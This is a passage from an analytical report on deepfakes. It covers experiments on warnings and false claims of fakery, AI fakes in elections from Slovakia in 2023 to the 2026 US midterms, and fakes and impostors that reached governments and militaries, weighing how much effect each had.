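The general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's main experiment also weakened the effect of true evidence. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the control group rated Carter −0.29, and people who watched his real confession without a warning rated him 2.18. With the general warning, the rating was 1.49, so the warning removed about 28% of the confession's effect. It removed about 58% of the deepfake's effect, but viewers who read it were no more likely to say that their video was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using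 general warnings at all.

Doubt can come from partisanship as well as from warnings. In a second task, Barari and colleagues showed participants a mixture of real and fake news clips. People were more inclined to call a real video fake when it embarrassed their own side or flattered the other. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats recognised as real some genuine footage of Obama hinting to Russia's president about a deal after the election. A genuine clip of Trump urging precautions against COVID-19 was accepted by 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. In the Irish experiment, a third of participants picked out a true story as fake.

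Teaching people to spot deepfakes may avoid some of this damage, but researchers have to test the training on enough real videos. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which training improved accuracy by 24 percentage points. The experiment used 25 deepfakes and only 4 real videos, so a participant who called everything fake would have scored 86%. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested short lessons on telling AI-made images from real ones and found that people improved without losing trust in real images.

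### The liar's dividend in experiments

A politician who calls a real recording fake is trying to create the same doubt. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether this works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, then read an invented response. In some versions the politician claimed that the story was misinformation, and in others the politician apologised or said nothing.

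Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that false claims of fakery raised support for politicians of both parties. The claims worked against written reports, and did so better than apologising or staying silent, but the evidence that they worked against video was much weaker. Saying that nobody can tell what is true any more did not help, though there were some signs that blaming political opponents did.

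Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that video resists such denials, because participants in the American experiments already knew roughly half of the videos, and familiar videos are harder to deny. At the University of Würzburg, they therefore showed 182 German-speaking participants videos of two little-known American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

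Politicians who made the false claim scored higher on leadership ability than those who apologised (4.39 and 4.07 against 2.97 and 3.01 on a seven-point scale). People who read the false claim were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the genuine video.

But this result contradicts the American one less directly than it seems, because Schiff and colleagues compared a denial of video evidence with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. Some of the gap of about 1.2 points therefore probably exists because apologising hurt the politician. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that viewers' doubts about the video account for only 0.2 points of the gap. A flat denial may also make a politician look more decisive, one of the qualities participants rated. Most participants were students, and the experiment lacked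 a comparison group that read no response.

Neither set of experiments found that false claims of fakery lowered people's general trust in the media. The Würzburg participants doubted the video even without such a claim. After reading the politician's apology, they rated one of the two genuine videos 4.09 on average, on a scale where 1 meant unmanipulated, 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated.

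## Deepfakes in elections, 2023 to 2026

Researchers running a survey experiment make sure that participants see the deepfake, but voters in an election may never come across it, and nobody keeps a full record of who did. Before 2024, when nearly half of the world's people could vote in national elections, forecasters disagreed about how much generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) would affect the results.

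### Two forecasts about generative AI

Many officials and journalists expected deepfakes to do great harm. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to *The AI Election Panic* (Tech Policy Press). The Atlantic Council (2024) quotes an April 2024 *Washington Post* headline saying that deepfakes threatened to upend elections around the world and that no one could stop them. The usual reasoning was that AI would make false material more plentiful, more convincing and easier to tailor to each voter.

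Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) rejected all three points in *Misinformation reloaded?* They argued that false stories were already free, plentiful and mostly unread, and that making more would matter only if people wanted misinformation and could not find enough of it. The few people who consume most of it seek it out and already find enough. Everyone else has limited attention, which AI does not increase.

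They gave a similar answer on quality. Forgers had owned Photoshop for decades and often did not bother to make their fakes look better. Reliable outlets can also use AI to improve their work, and people read far more reliable news than misinformation. AI would therefore have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance between them. The main cost of tailored messages is reaching voters, which AI does not make much cheaper.

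Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and acknowledged that AI might do more damage elsewhere. Their argument also concerns what people read over months, so it applies less to a single false claim that spreads across a country two days before a vote, as one did in Slovakia in September 2023.

### The Slovak recording

Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023 was mainly a contest between Robert Fico, a former prime minister who wanted to end military aid to Ukraine, and Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia. Two days before the vote, a recording spread in which Šimečka and Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist, seemed to discuss rigging the election. Savoia writes in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger* that the supposed plan included buying votes from the country's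 Roma minority. The far-right party Republika had also posted a fake in which Šimečka promised to raise the price of beer.

The recording of the supposed plot was crude. The International Press Institute describes poor sound that did not seem authentic, over a subtitled still picture of the two speakers. Both speakers immediately denied it, and fact-checkers confirmed that it was fake. But it appeared during Slovakia's pre-election "silence period", when the law stops the media from discussing the campaign, so the denials were harder to spread. Chesney and Citron had warned about this kind of "decisional chokepoint".

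*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the recording spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, posted it to his more than 10,000 Telegram followers. Savoia writes that millions of people heard the two fakes but gives no source for the figure, which would be a large share of a country with about 4.4 million voters.

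Fico's party, Smer, won 22.9% of the vote and Progressive Slovakia 18.0%. Because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead (23.5% to 21.9% in one), some commentators concluded that the fake had changed the result. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) asserted it "swung" the election.

The gap between the exit polls and the count is poor evidence that the recording turned voters against Šimečka. Pollsters questioned people who had already voted, so the exit polls would have reflected any votes he lost because of it. The gap is a polling error. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, attribute it partly to distrustful Fico supporters who refused to talk to pollsters. Smer had also led most polls in the months before the recording appeared.

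The size of the margin is another reason to doubt that the recording gave Smer its lead. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia, so the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Even if a million voters heard it, and a fifth of them had planned to vote for Progressive Slovakia, more than a third of those 200,000 would have had to switch to Smer within two days. If they stayed at home instead, about three quarters of them would have had to do so.

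*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* proposes that the recording helped Fico in another way, by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls for him. The paper describes its analysis as speculative. About 90,000 more people voted than in 2020, fewer than Smer's lead, and most of them must have had other reasons to vote. Turnout might have fallen without the recording, but there is no sign of that.

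A much smaller effect could still have changed who governed. Fico needed the Slovak National Party for his majority, and the party cleared the 5% threshold for seats by fewer than 20,000 votes. If that many people voted for the party because of the recording, it decided the government, but nobody has shown that anyone did.

De Nadal and Jančárik think that older causes explain Fico's victory better than the recording does, including years of pro-Russian propaganda, weariness with the war in Ukraine and low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed disinformation about election manipulation. The recording could do little to change the minds of listeners who already believed that elections were rigged.

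De Nadal and Jančárik also question whether Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument fits a country like Slovakia. People who distrust the mainstream media look for alternatives, so they probably consume more misinformation than surveys in richer countries suggest. Researchers cannot see much of what circulates on Telegram and WhatsApp. Prominent politicians also shared the recording, which gave it an audience that an anonymous forger could not have reached. These are good reasons to doubt that the fake had no effect, but they do not show how large any effect was.

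### What appeared in 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to read out his typed messages. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

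The News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes" as AI fakes about the American election. Cheap fakes are made by cropping, slowing or relabelling real material. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections between January 2023 and its May 2024 report, according to TechInformed. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the institute later identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) quotes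 a later report by the institute, which found far more cases in the American campaign, though still a moderate number.

Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told the British Parliament in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. These falsehoods were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed them often agreed with them already. Stockwell also reported that women politicians depicted in deepfake pornography described feeling sick and distressed, and that one British candidate received online abuse after an edited-looking profile picture led to rumours that the candidate was an AI invention.

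The best-known American fake of 2024 was a January phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Up to 20,000 voters received it. The New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The political consultant who hired him was fined $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

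The biggest false stories of autumn 2024 did not depend on AI. Donald Trump's claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets spread from a televised debate. Trump also shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, but the post mixed AI images with a genuine photograph of a supporter and an image labelled "satire".

As far as these records show, the warnings of an upheaval in 2024 were wrong. Simon and Altay (2025) say in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the year's events supported their scepticism. They were judging their own forecast, as were Kapoor and Narayanan, who had made a similar one. The Turing Institute reached the same conclusion, which is stronger evidence because its May 2024 report had warned that AI could undermine democracy.

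The 2024 elections were a weak test of the claim that more supply makes no difference, because the recorded supply was small. The database Kapoor and Narayanan used listed 78 cases worldwide, and a similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, had 133. They acknowledge that their source may have missed many cases, and private messages would be the easiest to miss. Lack of skill may also have limited AI use. Simon and Altay cite a report from a Democratic-aligned group which found that most campaign teams used AI for small tasks such as drafting emails, and that many staff did not know how to do more with it.

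### False withdrawals and boycotts

On the night of 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video styled as a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI imitation of a newsreader announced that the left-wing independent Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The video then showed a fake Connolly making the announcement while a supporter cried out, and an imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent said the election was cancelled and Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

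The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and had nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares on Facebook, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). It also circulated on X. Meta removed the account after a newspaper contacted the company. Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, also raised concerns, and its chairperson later called the episode an "AI-based attempt to mislead voters" in the commission's *Annual Report* (2026).

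This fake could have worked just by persuading people that there was no point in voting, without changing anyone's opinion of Connolly. But anyone could check it within minutes, because every real news outlet was still covering the race. In Pakistan's 2024 election, fake recordings showed the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan and others in his party calling for a boycott, according to *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media*. Khan's supporters may have found the recordings harder to check, since they could not hear from him directly.

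Connolly led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in the last poll before the video and won with 63% of the valid votes, a margin of almost half a million votes. Connolly would have won even if everyone who watched the video on Facebook had stayed at home. The fake therefore did not change the winner, though Connolly might have won a few thousand more votes without it.

Ireland is one of the few places where researchers were already surveying the same voters before, during and after such an incident. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) surveyed 1,312 people three times, with the second survey running from 17 to 23 October. The published summary does not mention the deepfake, and the survey was probably too small to detect its effect. The Facebook views equal less than 1% of Ireland's 3.6 million registered voters,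 so only about 11 of the people surveyed would have seen the video there, and if it stopped one in ten viewers from voting, the survey would include only about one such person.

### AI video from the governing party in Hungary

The fakes in Slovakia and Ireland came from obscure sources, but in Hungary senior figures in the governing party, Fidesz, openly published AI-generated video before the April 2026 election. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, the political director of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán (no relation), posted a video in which an AI imitation of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, promised to cut pensions. Magyar filed a criminal complaint.

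In February 2026 a Fidesz branch published an AI film of a small girl waiting for her father, who is then executed as a prisoner of war. The film was propaganda against Magyar's party, which Fidesz accused of wanting to drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. It depicted a hypothetical future, so it was not fabricated evidence in the way the pension video was.

Fidesz lost the election heavily after 16 years in power. The result is little help in judging the videos' effect, because Fidesz might have done even worse without them. Connolly's landslide was similarly little help in judging the effect of the Irish video.

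### The American midterms of 2026

By 2026, American campaigns were paying to air AI-generated scenes on television. Wesleyan University researchers who track political advertising counted over 200 ads that used AI before the 3 November midterm elections, with more than $137 million spent on them (Chris Walker, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*, 2026). Republican candidates and their allies produced more than 80% of the ads. For comparison, Simon and Altay put total spending in the 2024 election cycle at more than $15 billion.

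Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fakes would have difficulty reaching people, but a campaign can pay to show them to people who are not looking for misinformation. It must still persuade those people. Simon and Altay cite a 2023 experiment that sent persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only minimal effects. AI makes attack advertisements cheaper, but there is little reason to think that it makes voters much easier to persuade.

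Some of the advertisements invented events. One showed New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, walking with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him not to say "affordable". The conversation never happened, and the advertisement carried no disclaimer.

Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released a realistic advertisement in which an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico spoke about God, Christianity and biological sex. Josephine Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that it drew on Talarico's real statements but changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. Viewers who concluded that Talarico held controversial views on these subjects would have been partly right, but if they thought the footage was genuine, they would have been wrong about what he had said and when. Sarah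 Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, thought Paxton would have done better to use the real quotations on their own, because voters in both parties distrust AI.

From early September, videos on X made to look like news reports, with the logos of real news organisations, showed AI imitations of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urging people not to vote for Democrats. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian accounts, linked the videos to a Russian network called Matryoshka. In October, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, Democrats on Congress's intelligence committees, said that a classified report blamed Russia for an AI disinformation campaign against candidates, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

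The view counts of these videos greatly overstate their reach. Bloomberg found that Russian posts could gain up to 200,000 views within an hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts, because the operators were faking engagement. On 20 October, another Russian operation, Storm-1516, spread videos that falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault. One post had more than 1.3 million views, but it is unclear from that figure how many of the viewers were real people or lived in Texas.

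Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and placed almost 100 fabricated articles in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The articles gained the outlets' readers and reputation, which fits Simon and Altay's view that a trusted source matters more than a realistic picture.

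By 2026, realistic fakes were very easy to make. Between February and October that year, Ahmed and others at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, asked AI tools to produce deceptive election material. Every tool they tested made something convincing, such as a picture of a person stuffing a drop box with ballots or a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to identify such images as fake, even when they had made them. By October, ChatGPT was responding to these requests with cartoons, but Google's Gemini no longer added the visible watermark it had used in the spring.

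### Which fakes posed as evidence

| Material | What it showed | How its makers presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak recording, 2023 | Šimečka plotting to rig the election | As a real conversation |
| Biden telephone call, 2024 | Biden telling Democrats not to vote | As Biden's own voice |
| Indonesian campaign avatars, 2024 | A former general as a likeable cartoon | As an obvious fiction |
| Irish bulletin, 2025 | Connolly withdrawing | As a news report, though from an account with "AI" in its name |
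| Fidesz war film, 2026 | A Hungarian prisoner's execution | As a warning about the future |
| Hochul advertisement, 2026 | An invented conversation with Mamdani | With no disclaimer |
| Paxton advertisement, 2026 | Talarico's remarks, some of them reworded | As realistic footage of Talarico |
| Spencer Pratt's Los Angeles mayoral videos, 2026 | Cartoonish scenes | As obvious fictions |
| Celebrity videos, 2026 | Film stars and a singer opposing Democrats | As news reports |

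Most American state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose AI use, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Some states are more lenient about satire, which campaigns can use as a defence. When New York Democrats asked officials to investigate an AI advertisement from the Republican campaign for governor over missing labels, the Republican candidate called it satire. Disclosure rules also do not stop foreign networks that ignore them, and many viewers in the fake-confession experiments still relied on the video after reading a warning.

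### Votes that nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured how many votes a deepfake changed in any of these elections. The Turing Institute based its conclusions on how many fakes circulated and who engaged with them. Election results do not show a fake's effect either, because they also reflect everything else in the campaign. A candidate could lose thousands of votes to a fake and still win, or suffer a surprising defeat after a fake that changed no votes.

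Television advertising offers the best chance of measuring how deepfakes affect votes. Researchers could compare the vote in areas where an AI advertisement ran often with the vote in similar areas where it did not, much as DellaVigna and Kaplan did with Fox News. That would measure the effect of the whole advertisement. To find out what the AI footage added, a campaign would also have to choose areas at random, run an ordinary advertisement there making the same accusation, and share the results.

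## AI fakes that reached governments and armies, 2019 to 2026

AI fakes have reached ministers, military planners and at least one head of state, but nobody has shown that a government went to war, surrendered or broke off relations because its leaders believed one.

### A genuine video and a coup attempt in Gabon

In October 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke while visiting Saudi Arabia. His government said little about his health, and few Gabonese saw him for the rest of the year. In his televised New Year address, his face was stiff and he hardly blinked, and an opposition politician called the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state radio station in Libreville, the capital, and called for an uprising. Loyal troops defeated them within hours.

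*Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of detection methods, attributes the coup attempt in Gabon, which it misdates to 2018, to the plotters' claim that the video was a deepfake. But in the statement they read on the radio, the plotters complained that the speech had deepened doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern. Viewers could reasonably have had such doubts after watching a genuine video of a man recovering from a stroke. Specialists later found no convincing sign that the video had been manipulated, and Bongo returned to public life and governed until other officers overthrew him in 2023. Suspicion of a fake may have helped the plotters, but they could have made a case against him from his illness and his government's secrecy alone.

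Another doubtful claim in the same review is that a 2019 sex video that seemed to show Malaysia's economic affairs minister was a deepfake. The minister and the prime minister called the video a fabrication, but another man said that he was in it and that it was real, and nobody publicly proved that it was altered.

### Ukraine

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. In it he seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. His head looked too big for his body, and his voice sounded wrong. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) recounts that Zelensky quickly posted a genuine video denying it. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

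Zelensky was a difficult target for a fake surrender. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release one. He had been filming himself in Kyiv almost every day, so people knew how he looked and spoke, and expected to hear from him again within hours. Soldiers also take orders from their commanders, not from a news website. Bongo, by contrast, had been ill and mostly out of sight, so he could not easily show that a genuine video was real.

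Doubt about real footage may have been the larger problem in Ukraine. For *Do Deepfake Videos Undermine our Epistemic Trust?*, researchers at University College Cork collected tweets about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022 (4,869 tweets, according to Gizmodo). Much of the misinformation in them came from people who called real material fake, and some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. Since the researchers searched for tweets about deepfakes, their sample does not show how common such doubts were among everyone following the war.

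At least one senior official repeated a fake about the war. In February 2024 a deepfake France 24 bulletin claimed that French President Emmanuel Macron had called off a trip to Kyiv because of an assassination plot. Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president and the deputy head of its Security Council, posted about it as if it were real, according to AAP FactCheck's *Deepfake TV report fabricates assassination plot*. He may have believed it or just found it useful. Russia did nothing differently as a result.

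In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread fake videos in which two Ukrainian members of parliament seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The website gen-ai.news (2026), in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*, cites NewsGuard's count of about 130,000 views in two weeks. Even if each view came from a different person in Ukraine, which is unlikely, the videos would have reached less than 1% of the population.

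### A false explosion and the stock market

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a building that was supposed to be the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The picture was probably AI-generated. Several accounts with paid verification badges posted it, including one that falsely used Bloomberg's name. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The fire department in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands, announced that there had been no explosion.

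A fall of 0.3% is within the range of an ordinary morning, so the main evidence that the picture caused it is the timing. A better-known hoax in April 2013 had a larger effect without any picture. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The index fell by almost 1% and also recovered within minutes. Traders and trading software react to the source of a report, and the news agency's own account was a much more credible source than an imitation of Bloomberg.

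Traders are easier to rush into acting on a false report than governments are. A trader who stops to check a report of an explosion may have to sell at a lower price than those who did not check, so it can be rational to sell on a report that is probably false. Most traders can also reverse the mistake cheaply by buying the shares back, but a government cannot undo a missile launch.

### Impostors who contacted officials

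In June 2025 an impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and used AI to imitate his voice and writing. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US state governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voice messages. Baig, a researcher at the Centre for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, says the aim was to get information from Rubio's counterparts. American officials called the attempt unsuccessful and not very sophisticated, and the State Department warned its embassies in July.

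Impostors have had longer conversations on video. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each spoke to a man who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, grew suspicious when he began talking about sending refugees home to fight, but Vienna's mayor finished the call without noticing anything. Newspapers reported a deepfake, but German journalists later found that the pictures matched a genuine interview with Klitschko, so the hoaxers may have used edited footage instead.

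In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin thought this was out of character for Kuleba and ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

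Giffey and Cardin became suspicious because of what their callers wanted, not because of the video image. An impostor who only asked for routine information, or confirmed what Cardin already thought, would have been harder to catch. Some successful fakes have probably stayed secret, as with wartime deceptions.

### The coup in Paris that never happened

On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook. It shows a reporter for a nonexistent channel, "Live 24", standing in front of the Eiffel Tower among flashing police lights, with a soldier on guard and a helicopter overhead. She announces that a colonel has led a coup in France and that Macron may have lost power.

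View counts for the fake video of a coup in France range from 12 million in Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) to 20 million in one of the news reports collected in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm*. Some of the difference is probably because journalists checked on different dates. On 14 December, an African head of state whom Macron has not named messaged him on Facebook. Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’* quotes the message as "My dear president. What's happening in your country? I'm very worried."

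Macron was amused at first, then had his staff ask Facebook's owner, Meta, to remove the video. Nordstrom (2025) reports that Meta refused because the video did not break its rules. On 16 December Macron told an audience in Marseille that the platforms "are mocking us". The next morning the video was still online, with a small label warning that it might have been digitally created or altered. Heise's *Fake news about coup* reports that the boy deleted it himself shortly after *Le Monde* phoned him.

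The boy wanted to make money. He had learned to make AI videos from a YouTube course and found that fake news drew the most viewers. The coup video earned him seven euros, but he also used it to advertise lessons at about ten euros an hour, and at least five people got in touch. He apologised to *Le Monde* and said he had not wanted to get into politics, but he told the news agency AFP that he had also wanted "to scare people" and had no regrets because, he said, the French media published falsehoods about his region.

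Recent events in West Africa make the head of state's alarm easier to understand. Soldiers had seized power in Guinea-Bissau in November and attempted a coup in Benin two days before the boy posted his video. DUBAWA's fact-checkers think the region's real coups helped fake coup stories spread in 2025. A leader who has seen several neighbouring governments fall may overestimate the chance of a coup elsewhere.

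Suppose a coup in Paris would certainly produce a report like this one, and a convincing fake has a 1% chance of appearing in any week without a coup. A viewer who puts the chance of a French coup in a given week at 1 in 10,000 should still think it only about 1% likely after seeing the video. Someone who starts at 1 in 50 should think it 67% likely. Suppose either viewer then writes to Macron, and a reassuring reply would come 95% of the time if there were no coup and 5% of the time if there were, since plotters could be holding his phone. Calling an embassy in Paris would be an equally reliable second check.

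| Belief in a coup before the video | After the video | After Macron's reply | After the embassy's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 10% | 0.6% |

The head of state who messaged Macron about the video did what a careful government should do, and Macron settled the matter by replying and then appearing in public. The video's millions of views had no known effect on any state's conduct. However, Macron is the only source for the story, and he told it while arguing for tighter rules on platforms. He had no obvious reason to invent it, but it is unclear whether the other leader believed the video or was only checking.

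### War footage in South Asia and the Middle East

India bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. A deepfake of the Pakistani army's chief spokesman seeming to admit the loss of two aircraft drew hundreds of thousands of views on X. Much of the false material involved no AI. Indian television channels reported that the Indian navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, which it had not attacked, and people on both sides passed off video game footage as combat.

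On 15 May 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that a British newspaper, *The Daily Telegraph*, had called his country's air force the king of the skies. He was relying on a fabricated front page, which the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed. The fighting with India had already stopped on 10 May, when Pakistan's director-general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart on a dedicated line between the two armies and they agreed a ceasefire. False reports may have made the public on both sides more eager to fight, but the officers who ended the fighting did not have to rely on them.

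During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC journalists found that the three most viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. On 23 June, Israel bombed the gate of Evin prison in Tehran, and its foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted a short black-and-white video that seemed to show the explosion. Forensic specialists concluded that the video was probably AI-generated. Because the bombing was real, the video probably misled viewers only about the details, as Khaldei's retouched flag photograph did.

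Doubt about genuine pictures continued when fighting involving Iran resumed in 2026. The regulation blog compliancehub.wiki reports that users mistook authentic footage for fake and that some people deliberately exploited the confusion. This evidence is thin, but it agrees with what the Cork researchers found in Ukraine.

### Real recordings that officials called fake

A civil war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces began in April 2023. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) studied the most-liked replies to two posts on X about recordings from the conflict.

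The first recording was an AI fake, posted in March 2024 by an Israeli news presenter, in which the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82% rejected the post and 9% trusted it, but few people had noticed signs of AI. Mohamed sorted the reasons for rejection into themes, and 37% concerned distrust of the presenter, while only 10% concerned AI. About 16% came from people who believed the recording was real but defended what al-Burhan seemed to say in it, so the fake failed to persuade them.

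The second recording, a leaked conversation between the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men, was genuine, but in 2023 Ardol claimed that AI had produced it. Of 105 replies, only 2% came from people who believed him and 91% from people who did not. Commenters pointed out that the speakers interrupted each other and shared private jokes, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. That argument was sensible in 2023, but newer AI tools have weakened it. Ardol's failure does not contradict the experiments in which false claims of fakery helped politicians, since many of the commenters already had a low opinion of him and the most-liked replies on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion.

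Sudan's national television broadcast another AI recording as real. It portrayed the paramilitary leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, plotting with civilian politicians. Members of the public had made it as satire or as a warning and had said it was AI-generated, but it was useful to the army's side. Rumours also circulated in 2023 that Dagalo was dead and that his videos were deepfakes. They became much harder to maintain after he travelled abroad in December and met several African presidents in person.

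Heads of state can also benefit from doubt about whether footage is real. In September 2025 President Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already told reporters it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just blame AI.

Macron's complaint about pictures of unrest in France was better founded but vague. After riots on 17 October 2026, people shared a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear whom rioters had supposedly stripped and robbed. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) identified it as a fake. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) reported that one post with such a picture had passed 3 million views by 19 October, and that Paris prosecutors had no information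 supporting the alleged assault.

On 21 October, in Doha, Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI images and false accounts of the riots. *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he criticised Trump and others for exploiting the unrest. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not identify the images he meant. The violence was real, so a general warning from the president could lead people to doubt genuine footage of it. Identifying the picture of the couple would have avoided most of that risk.

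### What protects a state

According to CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, most people's main defence is still their own ability to recognise AI material. Governments also collect intelligence and can ask the person in the video, their own embassy or an ally. A forger would have to fake those answers too.

These checks also work against older kinds of false evidence. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister phoned several Western counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The Russian foreign ministry published photographs as proof. Slovenia's government replied that one was its own 2010 photograph of smoke detectors. At Ukraine's request, international inspectors visited the sites Russia had named and found no sign of such work. Western governments had rejected the claim from the start, so the inspections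 mattered mainly for undecided countries.

Leaders may not have enough time to check whether evidence is real. On 9 November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into the computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The false warning was as convincing as a deepfake because it came through the military's own warning system. Officers checked the raw satellite and radar data, saw no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more.

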